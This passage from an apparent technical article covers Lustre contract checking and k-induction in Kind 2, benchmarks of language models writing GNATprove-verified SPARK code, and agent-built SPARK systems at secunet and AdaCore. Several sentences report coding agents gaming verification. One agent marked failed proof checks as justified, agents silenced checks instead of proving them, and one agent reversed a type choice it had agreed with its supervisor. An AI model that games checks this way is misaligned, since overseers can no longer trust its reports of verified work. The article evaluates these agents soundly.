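  assume i >= 0;
  guarantee s >= 0; *)
```

According to lecture notes from the University of Iowa, a node respects its contract if the guarantee always holds in every run in which the assumption always holds. If another node calls `sum` and never passes it a negative input, the proof for the caller can use `sum`'s contract instead of its equations. GNATprove treats calls the same way, and the tool AGREE applies this method to models of whole systems. Contracts are optional in Lustre, though. Nodes can't be recursive, so a model checker can instead replace every call with the equations of the called node, but this makes the formulas larger.

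Older Lustre programs state assumptions with `assert`, which is riskier than stating them in a contract. Larraz and colleagues describe these assertions as unchecked and recommend contract assumptions, which Kind 2 can check wherever another node calls the one with the contract.

A contract can also divide a node's behaviour into modes, each with a condition and the guarantees that apply under it. The Kind 2 manual gives the example of a node that counts how often a trigger has fired. In one mode, the trigger has never fired and the count must be zero. In the other, it has fired and the count must be positive. Kind 2 checks that at least one mode applies at every step, which catches situations the specification doesn't cover.

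Kind 2 can also check for two kinds of mistake in the contracts themselves. The first is a contract that no program can meet. Suppose a node has input `x`, output `y` and the contract `guarantee true -> (pre y = x)`. This requires each output to equal the next input, so a program would have to predict the future. Kind 2 can detect this and show a run after which no output satisfies the contract, such as an output of 0 followed by an input of 1. This check matters most when engineers write the contracts first, because Kind 2 otherwise assumes that a component with a contract and no equations can exist. The second is a vacuous proof, which succeeds only because its condition never arises. If a programmer writes `check A provided B`, Kind 2 tries to prove that B implies A, and also looks for a run in which B is true.

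### k-induction on two counters

The following node, simplified from an example in Kind 2's manual, compares two counters. The first counter uses two true-or-false values and the second uses an integer. Each should signal at every fourth step.

```lustre
node compare () returns (ok: bool);
var a, b: bool; t: int;
let
  a = false fby (not b);
  b = false fby a;
  t = 0 fby (if t = 3 then 0 else t + 1);
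  ok = ((a and b) = (t = 2));
tel
```

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | false | true | true | false | false | true | true |
| `b` | false | false | true | true | false | false | true |
| `a and b` | false | false | true | false | false | false | true |
| `t` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `t = 2` | false | false | true | false | false | false | true |

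The outputs agree at these seven steps. To prove that they always agree, k-induction needs two results, where P is the property and k is a number the tool chooses:

The base case is that P holds at steps 0 to k − 1. The induction step is that if P holds at any k consecutive steps, it also holds at the next one.

In the induction step the solver knows the transition relation but not the initial condition. "Any k consecutive steps" therefore includes sequences that the program could never produce. With k = 3, the solver finds one of these:

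| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | false | false | true | true |
| `b` | true | false | false | true |
| `a and b` | false | false | false | true |
| `t` | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| `t = 2` | false | false | false | false |

Each column follows from the one before by the program's equations. The outputs agree three times and then differ. But `t` starts at 4, a value it never has in a real run, and because it has already passed 3, it never stops increasing. *PKind* (Kahsai, 2011), a description of an earlier Lustre model checker, explains that a failed induction step may start from an unreachable state, so the failure isn't evidence of a bug. P is still neither proved nor disproved, so the tool tries a larger k.

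With k = 4 the induction step succeeds. Whatever their starting values, `a` and `b` run through all four combinations in four steps, so `a and b` is true at exactly one of them. P holds at that step by assumption, so `t` is 2 there. From then on `t` continues with 3, 0, 1 and 2 in time with the other counter, and the outputs must agree at the fifth step. The base case covers steps 0 to 3, which the first table shows. Together these prove that the counters agree forever. (Some authors count k from 0. In the course notes by Tinelli (2008), *Verifying Safety Property of Lustre Programs*, this proof would have k = 3.)

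Now suppose the programmer writes 4 instead of 3 in the test, so that the third equation reads `t = 0 fby (if t = 4 then 0 else t + 1)`. This is an ordinary off-by-one slip. The integer counter now takes five steps to go round:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a and b` | false | false | true | false | false | false | true |
| `t` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
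| `t = 2` | false | false | true | false | false | false | false |

The outputs first differ at step 6, although `t` goes wrong at step 4. The base case fails once it includes step 6, and the tool returns the whole run as a counterexample. The run starts from the initial state and follows the equations, so unlike a GNATprove counterexample, it is guaranteed to be a real failure of the Lustre program.

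This node has no inputs, so anyone could find the fault by running it for seven steps. In the manual's original version, both counters have a reset input. A tester who reset them every five steps would never see the fault, but the solver searches for a sequence of inputs that exposes it.

### Missing invariants

A larger k doesn't always help. Tinelli gives the example of a counter C that goes 0, 1, 2 and starts again, with the property "X is true or C is at most 4", where X is an input that can change freely. The property is true, since C never exceeds 2. But in the induction step the solver can start C at 5, keep X true for k steps while C climbs, and then make X false. The solver can do this for every k, so the tool would keep increasing k forever.

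An invariant solves the problem. "C is at most 2" holds at the start, and if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. Once the tool has proved the invariant, it can assume it in the induction step, so the solver can no longer start C at 5. An invariant can also shorten a proof. In the pair of counters, adding 0 ≤ t ≤ 3 would reduce the necessary k from 4 to 3, and an invariant that matched each value of `t` with its values of `a` and `b` would reduce it to 1.

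Another remedy is to consider only runs that never repeat a state. Tinelli's counter has three reachable states, so every run without repetitions is short and the tool can check them all. This makes k-induction complete in principle for programs with finitely many states, meaning that it eventually proves or refutes every property, but no such remedy works for all Lustre programs.

Controllers for physical systems need invariants as well. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types (Extended)* (Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that must keep a tank between 1 and 19 litres. It opens a valve when the level falls to 1.5 litres and closes it at 18.5. The property is true, but the paper's verifier, which reasons from one step to the next, rejected it with a counterexample in which the tank held exactly 19 litres and the valve was open. The proof needed an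 extra invariant, that the controller always has at least one step in which to react. k-induction with k = 2 would also exclude the counterexample, because no safe level leads to 19 litres with the valve still open.

Kind 2 tries to find invariants by itself, running several methods in parallel and sharing their results between them. One method fills in templates such as "this variable is never greater than that one". Another, IC3, starts from states that would break the property and looks for facts that show the program can't reach them. A Lustre programmer may therefore get a proof without writing any invariants, which is much less common for SPARK code with loops.

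In 2008, Hagen and Tinelli tested this kind of automation with Kind, the predecessor of Kind 2. They collected 1,047 problems, some from industry, and made many of them by planting likely user errors in existing programs. The tools they compared disproved 447 of the properties, proved 376 and left 224, about a fifth, unsolved. Most of the solved problems were easy. Kind refuted 404 of the 447 false properties in a total of 32 seconds, with counterexamples of at most 13 steps, and proved 370 of the 376 true ones with k no greater than 12. The longest counterexample had 43 steps. Solvers are much better now, so the unsolved share is probably out of date, but the short counterexamples suggest that many ordinary mistakes show up within a few steps.

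A sound method can have an unsound implementation. Hagen and Tinelli excluded a tool called Nbac from the same comparison because it had reported as valid several properties for which at least two other tools had found counterexamples. Kind 2 can write out a certificate for each proof, which a separate program can check.

### Size and arithmetic

A program with 30 true-or-false variables has about a billion possible states, and each further variable doubles the number, which is known as the state explosion problem. SMT solvers avoid listing the states one by one, but the formula used in k-induction can also become very large because it contains a copy of the program for each step. For example, a ten-second delay in a controller that runs every 10 milliseconds lasts 1,000 steps, so a proof that has to follow the whole delay needs about 1,000 copies. *Generating Property-Directed Potential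 Invariants By Backward Analysis* (2013) reports that proofs often need hundreds or thousands of steps in practice, and gives this as the reason for research on finding invariants automatically.

Multiplying two variables can make even a small program hard to verify. According to Kind 2's manual, the tool will probably fail on most systems of any complexity once they contain an expression such as `x*y`, because the solver stops without an answer. The manual recommends moving the product into a separate function with a simpler contract. If x lies between 0 and 10 and y between 0 and 5, for example, the contract could guarantee a result between 0 and 50. Kind 2 then has to reason about the multiplication only once, in a very small proof, and can use the range everywhere else. This works only if the rest of the proof needs nothing more than the range.

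A property proved in Kind 2 may not hold for the compiled program. By default Kind 2 treats `int` as the mathematical integers, which have no largest value, while compilers use machine integers. For mathematical integers, k-induction proves the contract for `sum` with k = 1. With 32-bit integers the contract is false, because two successive inputs of 2³⁰ give a total of 2³¹, which wraps round to −2³¹. The old proofs of binary search contain the same mistake.

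Kind 2 now also has machine integer types, so its analysis includes wraparound if the programmer declares the variables as `int32`. Unlike GNATprove, Kind 2 doesn't treat overflow itself as an error. It reports overflow only if the wrapped value breaks a written property. Kind 2 has no similar option for `real` variables. It calculates with exact real numbers, while compiled programs use rounded floating-point numbers. Larraz and colleagues left floating-point types to future work, and Kind 2's current list of features still doesn't include them, so a proof that a temperature stays below a limit doesn't account for rounding in the compiled program.

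## How often does model-written SPARK pass the prover in tests?

Few people have measured how often a language model gets SPARK code through GNATprove. The results so far cover 61 small programs and come from one conference paper and a handful of posts on the Ada programmers' forum. Philipp ended up with every obligation proved in a large project, described in the next section, but a finished project doesn't show how often the agent failed along the way.

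A pass rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. One success is enough, so extra attempts help a lot. A model that solves a task one time in ten would solve it at least once in twelve independent attempts about 72% of the time. A model also has a better chance if it is given GNATprove's messages after a failure. GNATprove has effort levels from 0 to 4, and the higher ones generally use more solvers and give them more time, so a correct program can pass at level 4 and fail at level 1.

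### Putting annotations back

The first published test, in Cramer and McIntyre's *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025), had a model add proof hints to existing programs rather than write new ones. Cramer and McIntyre took 16 SPARK programs that GNATprove could already prove and deleted some of the loop invariants and other hints. Their tool, Marmaragan, then prompted the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to add hints, without changing the rest of the code, until the proof went through. The new hints could differ from the originals as long as GNATprove reported no errors and no unproved checks.

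Five deletion schemes produced 71 cases. Cramer and McIntyre kept a case only if GNATprove could no longer prove everything after the deletion.

| Deleted hints | Cases | Solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Every loop invariant, loop variant and assertion in the program | 14 | 5 |
| The last invariant of every loop | 12 | 6 |
| All hints in one loop that had at least two invariants | 16 | 4 |
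| The last invariant of one loop | 22 | 14 |
| One assertion | 7 | 7 |

In the `Find_Max` procedure from the section on SPARK, for example, the fourth scheme would delete the invariant that Max occurs in the part of the array already searched. GNATprove would then fail to prove the second half of the postcondition, and the model would have to work out the missing invariant from GNATprove's message. Assertions were much easier to restore than invariants. Oddly, GPT-4o did worse when one loop had lost all its hints than when the whole program had, probably because the one-loop scheme left out simple loops and could use the same difficult program several times.

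The paper's main result, 50.7%, is 36 solved cases out of 71, pooled across five runs. Each run allowed up to 12 answers per case, so a case counted as solved if any of up to 60 answers passed. Someone using the tool once would have seen a lower rate, since the best single runs solved 24 cases (34%). When Cramer and McIntyre repeated the two best settings, they solved 25 and 26 cases.

The five runs divided the 12 answers differently. Marmaragan can request several answers in parallel, and if none passes, it can start another round, giving the model a failed answer and GNATprove's messages about it. With n answers per round and r retries, the model produces at most n × (r + 1) answers.

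| Answers per round | Retries | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 18 |

Parallel answers give the model several independent starts, while retries let it use the prover's results. Cramer and McIntyre conclude that a balance works better than either extreme. That is plausible, but the differences are small, and the run with six answers and one retry ranks where it does because of a single scheme, the cases with one missing invariant. It solved 12 of those, while the other runs solved six or seven, and it did no better than the weakest run on the remaining schemes. Asking the model to explain the problem in words before solving it made no difference, with 25 cases solved.

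GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the programs, since most were public. The exceptions came from Argu, a tool for analysing formal models of argument. Cramer published it after the model's training data ended. The model solved 16 of the 36 Argu cases (44%) and 20 of the other 35 (57%). Memorisation could explain some of that gap, but Argu's subject is also more obscure than copying and searching arrays.

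Marmaragan's results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o is far behind current models. The task was also easier than writing verified code in one important way, because every case came from a program with a known proof. The code and contracts were therefore correct, and a solution existed. The paper doesn't state a prover level or time limit, so its results can't be compared exactly with those of later tests.

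### AdaCore's nineteen tasks

AdaCore has since published ada-eval, a set of programming tasks for testing models on Ada and SPARK. It records separately whether an answer builds, whether GNATprove proves it, and whether it passes tests. The best-documented scores come from outside the company. In 2026 clanker-lover, in *Steelman*, a thread on the Ada forum, presented a small model trained specifically to write Ada. Its developer is a self-taught engineer who does not program in Ada professionally. After another member pointed out ada-eval, a follow-up in *Steelman* gave results on its 19 SPARK tasks for the new model, which has 14 billion parameters, and for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6:

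| | Built | Proved | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 (84%) | 9 (47%) | 12 (63%) |
| Steelman | 11 (58%) | 3 (16%) | 10 (53%) |

At least three of Opus's programs and at least seven of Steelman's passed the tests without a complete proof. Some may have hidden bugs, while others may be correct but lack a loop invariant, and the totals don't show which are which. The follow-up describes Opus as much stronger at "proof engineering", which means writing the invariants and ghost functions that GNATprove needs and a compiler doesn't.

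The post omits the number of attempts, the prover's budget, and whether the models saw any feedback. Nineteen tasks are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of similar problems, nine successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 68%.

The comparison is more useful as a warning that compilation scores may not predict proof results. Until then, Steelman's developer had tested SPARK code only by compiling it. On a compilation test of 53 SPARK prompts, the model card *Steelman-14B-Ada v0.3* gives Steelman 79.2% and Opus 4.6 9.4%, the reverse of their order on proof. The test counted every warning and style violation as an error, so a stray space at the end of a line was enough to fail. Steelman had been trained on 6,110 examples that all compiled cleanly, and none of its training involved GNATprove. Even so, getting Ada to compile is a real obstacle for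 models. According to clanker-lover, most failures come from mistakes such as calling a package that doesn't exist or passing a value of the wrong type, rather than from syntax errors.

Opus 4.6 is older than the Opus 4.8 that Philipp used for part of the SSH project, and 47% is probably too low for the best current models. Some evidence supports this, though hardly any of it is numerical. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026), AdaCore's chief product officer, describes giving an agent a task much like Marmaragan's.

 

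Ochem had proved a set of memory-copying routines seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the proof no longer passed in newer versions of the prover. Ochem expected the repair to take several days. The agent finished it in about an hour, with a few high-level hints and no limit on how often it could run GNATprove. It then simplified the proof so that it passed at level 2 with a limit of 120 seconds per check, down from level 4 and 600 seconds. This is a single success that the vendor chose to publish, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

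Reports from users suggest the same. In *Best LLMs for ADA (SPARK)*, Robert recalls needing about four hours and 25 iterations with Google's Gemini in December 2025 to get one piece of code through GNATprove at level 4. He found the model much better some months later. Another user in the thread, who tests models on ada-eval, says that frontier models do "fantastically well" on its problems, which the user describes as small, and that GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 did best among open models. The user gives no scores but promises a fuller account later. The set-up they describe is generous, with the agent running a single command after every step to check that the code builds, reaches SPARK's silver level and passes the tests. Silver requires only the absence of run-time errors, so high scores would leave the proof of full specifications largely untested.

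### From zero to twenty-five

In August 2026 an Ada programmer tried a harder kind of task, in which the model gets a formal specification and must write a body that the prover accepts. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) included thousands of such tasks for Dafny, Verus and Lean, three other languages for verified programming, but none for SPARK. The programmer translated 26 of the Dafny tasks and wrote a reference solution for each. According to *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, GNATprove proved all 387 proof obligations in these solutions at level 2. The SPARK track rejects several kinds of false pass, which a later section covers.

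Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card. It had five attempts at each of 26 tasks and received GNATprove's messages after each failure, but it solved none of them. It did write a sound loop invariant for 22 of the tasks. A missing array initialisation caused every failure.

A small procedure shows how this typically happens. It copies an array and replaces negative numbers with zero:

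```ada
type Vector is array (1 .. 100) of Integer;

procedure Clip (A : Vector; R : out Vector)
  with Post => (for all J in A'Range =>
                  R (J) = Integer'Max (A (J), 0))
is
begin
   R := (others => 0);
   for I in A'Range loop
      R (I) := Integer'Max (A (I), 0);
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all J in A'First .. I =>
           R (J) = Integer'Max (A (J), 0));
   end loop;
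end Clip;
```

The first line of the body sets the whole array R to zero to prevent a false alarm. Flow analysis raises one in some cases, including this one, where the loop invariant reads elements of R while the loop is still filling the array. The line doesn't change the result, because the loop overwrites every zero.

The model therefore scored zero more because it did not know one SPARK convention than because it could not reason about loops. The result also shows the limits of feedback for a model of this size, which had four chances per task to act on the prover's messages and never found the fix.

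The programmer then gave the same model a short prose description of how to write such code. With one attempt per task and no feedback, the model solved 19 of the 26 tasks. In a further test, the programmer's system revised the description between rounds instead of having the model repair its code, and the total rose to 25.

As the programmer points out, the first description accounts for much of the score of 25. Four of the six additional successes came from prose written for earlier work, so the new rounds can account for at most two. Four tasks closely resembled ones that had shaped the description. Without them, the scores are 15 and 21 out of 22, or 68% and 95%. The programmer did not count the model's solution to one hard task, finding the index of the largest element, because somebody had read a correct answer before the model solved it.

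Going from zero to 19 is still a large change for a few paragraphs of advice. It makes a single pass rate for a model hard to interpret, because a model that fails every task may lack one fact that anyone could put in the prompt. The result doesn't show how a frontier model would do on these tasks, with or without the advice.

### Tasks that no model could pass

In *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*, the same programmer later reported that some of the translated tasks were defective. Four had postconditions that contradicted themselves, so no correct body exists. In a fifth, the obstacle was in an opening section of the file that the model was not allowed to edit. The score alone does not distinguish these defects from failures by the model.

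Impossible tasks cap the score. If five of 26 tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 21, or 81%, and a model that scored 19 would have solved 90% of the solvable tasks. The cap also makes strong models look more alike than they are, because none of them can score above it.

These defects are hard to reconcile with the published result. If the model passed 25 of 26 tasks, at most one could have been impossible, and the programmer had reported proved reference solutions for all 26. The defective tasks may have belonged to a larger set, or the programmer may have changed them before the run. Otherwise, some of the programs must have passed without really solving their tasks. The posts don't identify the defective tasks, so readers can't tell which explanation is right, and the programmer asks them to keep the defects in mind when interpreting the score.

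A sixth task was possible but needed a trick. It asks for the running products of an array of up to 14 numbers, each between −4 and 4. No product can exceed 4¹⁴, or 268,435,456, and the specification uses that number as the limit of the result type. At each step the program multiplies the previous product by the next element. As far as GNATprove knows from the types, the previous product could already be 4¹⁴, so the next one could be four times too large. *Proving a cumulative-product loop with a bounded result type* gives the natural remedy, an invariant stating that the product of the first n elements is at most 4ⁿ in size. To carry this from one pass to the next, the prover needs the fact that

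> 4ⁿ⁺¹ = 4 × 4ⁿ

and GNATprove could not establish it for a variable n. Three models of very different sizes, which had all received the correct invariant, wrote the right algorithm with the right bound, and the proof still failed. A forum member solved the problem by replacing the power with a table of its 15 possible values, from 1 to 268,435,456, which the solvers can check entry by entry.

Integers in Dafny have no upper limit, so this difficulty never arises there. Eight of nine frontier models solved the Dafny version, while none solved the Verus version. *AlgoVeri* (2026) criticises the vericoding benchmark for such mismatches between languages, which can make a difference in the tasks look like a difference in the models.

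The programmer proposes that every benchmark include a proof that each task can be solved. When every model fails a task, whoever runs the test should also check whether the prover accepts the known answer. This would catch impossible tasks, but not tasks that are too easy because their contracts require too little.

The programmer's next project had that second problem. *Fourteen proven cores* presents 14 small SPARK packages that a 27-billion-parameter model wrote, with all 232 obligations proved. Four of the packages took eight rounds in total, and only one of those four was right the first time. A forum member who read the code objected that most functions had no postcondition. One package defined properties with names like `Conserved` and `No_Component_Exceeds_Total` but never used them in a contract, so GNATprove did not check whether the package's main function satisfied them.

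## Can coding agents build whole systems in SPARK?

In 2026, coding agents built several sizeable programs in SPARK. The largest is a collection of security software from the German company secunet, with nearly 78,000 lines of code. A person directed the agents in each case, and for most of the code GNATprove proved only the absence of run-time errors. The evidence comes from the people who ran the projects. Philipp works for secunet, and nearly all the other cases come from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools.

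### How the secunet project worked

The agents in Philipp's project wrote cryptographic algorithms, including several meant to resist quantum computers, and software for the protocols that protect web traffic, remote logins and private networks. They also wrote a certificate authority, which issues digital identity certificates, and a client for the chat network Matrix. Many of these parts now form a messaging program that has its own network and graphics code and runs without an ordinary operating system.

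For each module, the agent started from a published standard or a plain-language description. It wrote tests first, then the types and contracts, and then the bodies with their loop invariants and ghost code. It then compiled the code, ran the tests and GNATprove, and worked on whatever failed.

Philipp ranks four kinds of automatic check by strength. Proof comes first because it covers every input. Known-answer tests come second. They run an algorithm on published inputs and compare the output byte for byte with the published results. They cover few inputs, but the expected results come from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST, so the agent can't build its own misreading of a standard into them. Interoperability tests come third. They connect the code to independent programs such as OpenSSH, and are the only automatic check on how a whole protocol behaves. The fourth kind covers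 properties for which the project had to construct a test. For example, encryption code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, or an attacker could learn about the key by timing the code. The project used TIMECOP and dudect to look for such leaks, and turned their output into a pass or fail that the agent could act on. The project ran about 1,600 tests across the collection.

The agent had an instruction file, which Philipp calls a skill, on how to write SPARK that GNATprove can handle and what to do about an unproved check. The agent first had to classify the check as a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing statement of what stays unchanged, or a limit of the prover. It then tried simple repairs, such as tighter types, more exact contracts, better invariants and lemmas, and gave the solvers more time only if these failed. This order avoids the common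 waste of giving solvers more time to prove something false, such as that a sum cannot overflow when its operands have no declared limits.

The first version of the file came from an AI research tool's report on SPARK. After each project the agent added what it had learned, so it had better advice for later modules. A second file, built the same way, covered Isabelle/HOL, which the agent needed for the two obligations the solvers could not prove.

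The human supervisor gave strategic hints, chose between options the agents proposed, and reviewed the specifications. The supervisor also had to notice when the prover's messages had stopped being useful and when the agents were silencing checks instead of proving them. According to Philipp, the supervisor wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for the agents' modules. The agents completed every module they attempted, although the SSH, Matrix and private-network software are prototypes. They abandoned only one task, a brief attempt to prove P ≠ NP, an open problem, because they had no way to check whether they were making progress.

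### What the 49,280 proofs cover

GNATprove proved every obligation in the collection, but the obligations cover much more in some modules than in others.

| Part | What GNATprove proved | Thousand lines | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Functional correctness of SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in the rest | 33.1 | 34,820 |
| IKEv2 (private networks) | No run-time errors | 6.7 | 2,039 |
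| TLS 1.3 and Matrix client | No run-time errors | 15.0 | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness of the parsing; no run-time errors in the code that handles signatures | 17.3 | 2,696 |
| SSH | No run-time errors | 3.8 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | 1.8 | 5,039 |
| Total | | 77.7 | 49,280 |

One example of the stronger proof is for X25519, an algorithm that two parties use to agree on a secret key. It calculates with whole numbers modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which are too large for a single machine integer. The specification is a ghost model that defines the arithmetic independently of how the machine stores the numbers. GNATprove showed that the real code always computes the result the model defines.

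None of the post-quantum algorithms has such a proof. GNATprove showed that they can't overflow or read outside an array, and the evidence that they encrypt or sign correctly comes from known-answer tests. One signature scheme also has a proof that a signature made with a newly generated key passes verification. No protocol has a proof that it follows its standard or keeps messages secret. Tests or human reviewers found some defects that remained after the proofs.

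A person wrote the hash map, a structure for looking up values by key, and its contracts, so it shouldn't count as agent-written code. Excluding it leaves 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations. The hash map makes up about 2% of the lines but 10% of the obligations. It has 2.8 obligations per line, compared with 0.3 for the SSH code and less than 0.2 for the certificate authority. Some of this difference comes from the kind of code, since arithmetic and array access produce many run-time checks. But detailed contracts also add obligations, so a collection can have a large total even when some of its modules have little specification.

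The line count is also slightly inflated, because the agent copied the logic of one post-quantum algorithm, FrodoKEM, for each key size instead of writing it once as generic code. Philipp says the code is reviewable but not always clean, and that some comments didn't match it. The code that opens network connections and obtains random numbers is outside SPARK, so GNATprove relies on its contracts without checking the bodies.

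### The claim of 20 to 40 times less supervision

Philipp estimates that the collection took 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable verification by hand would have cost in labour. The estimate rests on FrodoKEM alone. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The supervisor spent about six hours on the agent's version, so with 40-hour weeks the ratio is

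> 240 hours ÷ 6 hours = 40

Adding the time for review and for building the instruction file lowers the ratio to about 20, which implies roughly 12 hours in total.

Both ends of the range use the same 240 hours, so the range reflects uncertainty about the supervisor's time but not the developer's. If an experienced developer could have done the work in three weeks, the ratio would be 10 to 20. The calculation also leaves out the time the agent and the prover spent running, which is reasonable for estimating how many engineers a project needs but not for estimating how soon it would finish. The ratio doesn't apply to proving functional correctness, because neither version of FrodoKEM had such a proof.

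Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, but it is believable that supervising the agents takes less time than doing the work by hand. FrodoKEM, ML-KEM (another post-quantum algorithm) and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Even if the true ratio were a quarter of the lower estimate, one engineer could still supervise five times as much work as they could do by hand.

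### A thousand lines that GNATprove could not prove

A few months earlier, an agent at AdaCore had failed at the same level of proof on a much smaller program. AdaCore has a commercial interest in this work beyond the prover. In November 2026, its *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presented GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proof and links the code to its requirements. But AdaCore's staff have also published their failures in some detail.

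AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes how M. Anthony Aiello, who manages the company's commercial SPARK toolset, asked an agent to translate a C++ service called the Sensor Manager into SPARK. The service is part of OpenUxAS, a set of C++ services that exchange messages, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory uses for research on cooperating drones. AdaCore had already translated some of the others into SPARK by hand.

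The service had no tests and hardly any written requirements, so the agent first wrote both. It also built a system that sent the same messages to the C++ and SPARK versions and compared the replies. It then quickly produced about a thousand lines of SPARK that compiled, and used the comparison to find and fix a few bugs. Aiello thought the code was a good start, with sensible names and variables declared close to where the program used them.

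Then Aiello asked the agent to prove the code free of run-time errors. After a long and expensive run, it had proved almost nothing and had marked the failed checks as justified. Some of those checks had failed because of real bugs, which the agent had copied from the C++. The other obstacles were the way it had written the code and the limits of the solvers.

The core of the service had more than ten levels of nesting, including five loops inside one another. Each loop needs its own invariants, so a fact from the outermost level may have to appear in those of all the others. Aiello had the agent move the contents of many loops into separate procedures, leaving loops like this one:

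```ada
for I in Sensors'Range loop
   Update_Footprint (Sensors (I));
end loop;
```

If the work on one sensor doesn't depend on the others, GNATprove can prove `Update_Footprint` once from its own contract, without induction over the loop. The new procedures needed contracts, but much of that text would otherwise have been needed for assertions inside the loops.

The agent had also copied the C++ number types, such as 32-bit integers, whose ranges were too wide for GNATprove to rule out overflow. Aiello had the agent work out the narrowest justifiable ranges from the requirements, the message definitions and the C++ code. In a properly documented system, engineers would already have such limits for every sensor and motor.

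Even with good ranges, to prove floating-point calculations at level 2, the code also had to state the range of nearly every intermediate result in the key subprograms. At level 3, many of these statements were unnecessary, but each run took longer.

Trigonometry was harder because GNATprove assumes only that a sine lies between −1 and 1. If a camera always points between 10 and 90 degrees below the horizon, the sine of that angle is at least 0.17, so a program can safely divide by it. GNATprove would still report a possible division by zero, because its range for the sine includes zero. Aiello added an axiom, written as a ghost subprogram with a contract but no body, that gave a narrower range for the sine when the angle had a narrower range. Aiello justified the axiom by calculating the sine at both ends of the angle's range and noting that it moves steadily from one value to the other.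 Nobody proved the axiom formally, so the proof of the service depends on that argument.

This work took about two weeks, part-time, and produced a proof for much of the service. Aiello wrote the lessons into an instruction file. According to AdaCore, the agent completed the proof automatically with only the first draft of that file.

The result is encouraging, but AdaCore reports it in a single sentence and doesn't say whether the agent started again from the C++, from its own deeply nested code, or from the version Aiello had already helped to reorganise. The file was also based on problems in this same service. The successful run therefore shows that an agent can apply such advice, but it is weaker evidence that the advice would help with new programs.

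### Better advice or better models?

Two later AdaCore projects tested agents on other programs. In *MARS Rover GNC* (July 2026), Aiello used an agent to write and prove navigation software for a small simulated rover. The difficult part was the estimator, which combines readings from the wheels, a gyroscope and a satellite receiver to work out the rover's position and heading. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that alternates between predicting the next position and correcting the prediction when a new measurement arrives. The filter's arithmetic is mostly floating-point multiplication, which solvers handle badly.

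AdaCore's instruction file already recommended narrow number types, but the agent didn't reliably follow this advice during long proof runs. Aiello therefore asked for the types as a separate task before the proof began. The agent then took about four hours to prove the estimator free of run-time errors at level 2.

Its main technique was to move difficult calculations into about ten lemmas. A simplified one could read:

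```ada
procedure Lemma_Product (V, C : Float)
  with Ghost,
       Pre  => abs V <= 2.0 and abs C <= 1.0,
       Post => abs (V * C) <= 2.0;
```

Such a lemma has an empty body. Inside the full estimator, a solver has to find this fact among many others and can run out of time. In the lemma, it has only the two limits to consider.

The agent also went back on an agreement with Aiello by giving the filter's state an ordinary `Float` type again and putting the limits into preconditions. Aiello was annoyed at first, but decided that the agent had done what the request literally asked for. But the preconditions left a problem for the navigation loop that calls the estimator, because the loop now had to keep the state within those limits.

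A month later, AdaCore's *memcp* (2026) described a larger success. The memcp program stores records of past sessions so that coding agents can search them. An agent rewrote Aiello's working Python version in SPARK, producing all of the code. Completing the proof of the absence of run-time errors took just over a week of part-time supervision. The proof uses no `pragma Assume` and no checks justified by hand. The agent wrote and proved the parts that handle text and tool calls on its first pass.

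The instruction file may not be the main reason for the striking difference between April and August. The models had improved by August, and Aiello gives them much of the credit. The programs also differ, since most of memcp's own code handles text and does no trigonometry. None of these posts compares the same model on the same program with and without the file. The vericoding test in the previous section made this kind of comparison for short tasks, and a page of advice made an enormous difference to a small model. A frontier model probably needs such advice more for unusual features of SPARK than for ordinary code.

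### Proving more than the absence of errors

Aiello also wanted to prove that the rover's estimator would stay within its limits. The estimator makes a prediction every 40 milliseconds, but a new satellite position arrives only twice a second, so it may have to make 13 predictions in a row without a correction. The proof had to show that the estimator's state would stay within bounds throughout those predictions, and that the next correction would return it to a safe starting range.

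The agent could write contracts for this plan but could not prove them. A fuzzer, a tool that tries many inputs, showed that one of the lemmas the proof needed was false. In other attempts, the limits that GNATprove could establish grew too quickly from one prediction to the next. Even a limit that only doubled each time would be 8,192 times as large after 13 steps, though the real error might hardly have changed. Aiello gave up on the proof and had the program check the limits as it runs. If a check fails, the rover stops following its route and returns to its earlier mode of control. AdaCore concedes that SPARK was a poor choice for this property, which engineers can establish better with the ordinary mathematics of control systems.

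Aiello struggled to think of functional properties worth proving for memcp, a program that stores and searches text, and relied on tests that compared it with the Python version. Those tests found two differences that a proof about run-time errors could not have revealed.

Agents have done better where mathematics already defines the right answer. In October 2026 AdaCore reported that AI had written and proved AES, SHA-256 and HMAC, three standard cryptographic algorithms, at SPARK's platinum level with no human guidance. The specifications came from the US National Security Agency and were written in Cryptol, a language for defining such algorithms precisely. The same month AdaCore reported a full proof of the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which rearranges text so that it compresses better. Similarly, in the secunet collection, Philipp proved functional correctness for the algorithms whose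 mathematics was simple enough to model, but only the absence of run-time errors for the protocols.

### Code that GNATprove cannot see

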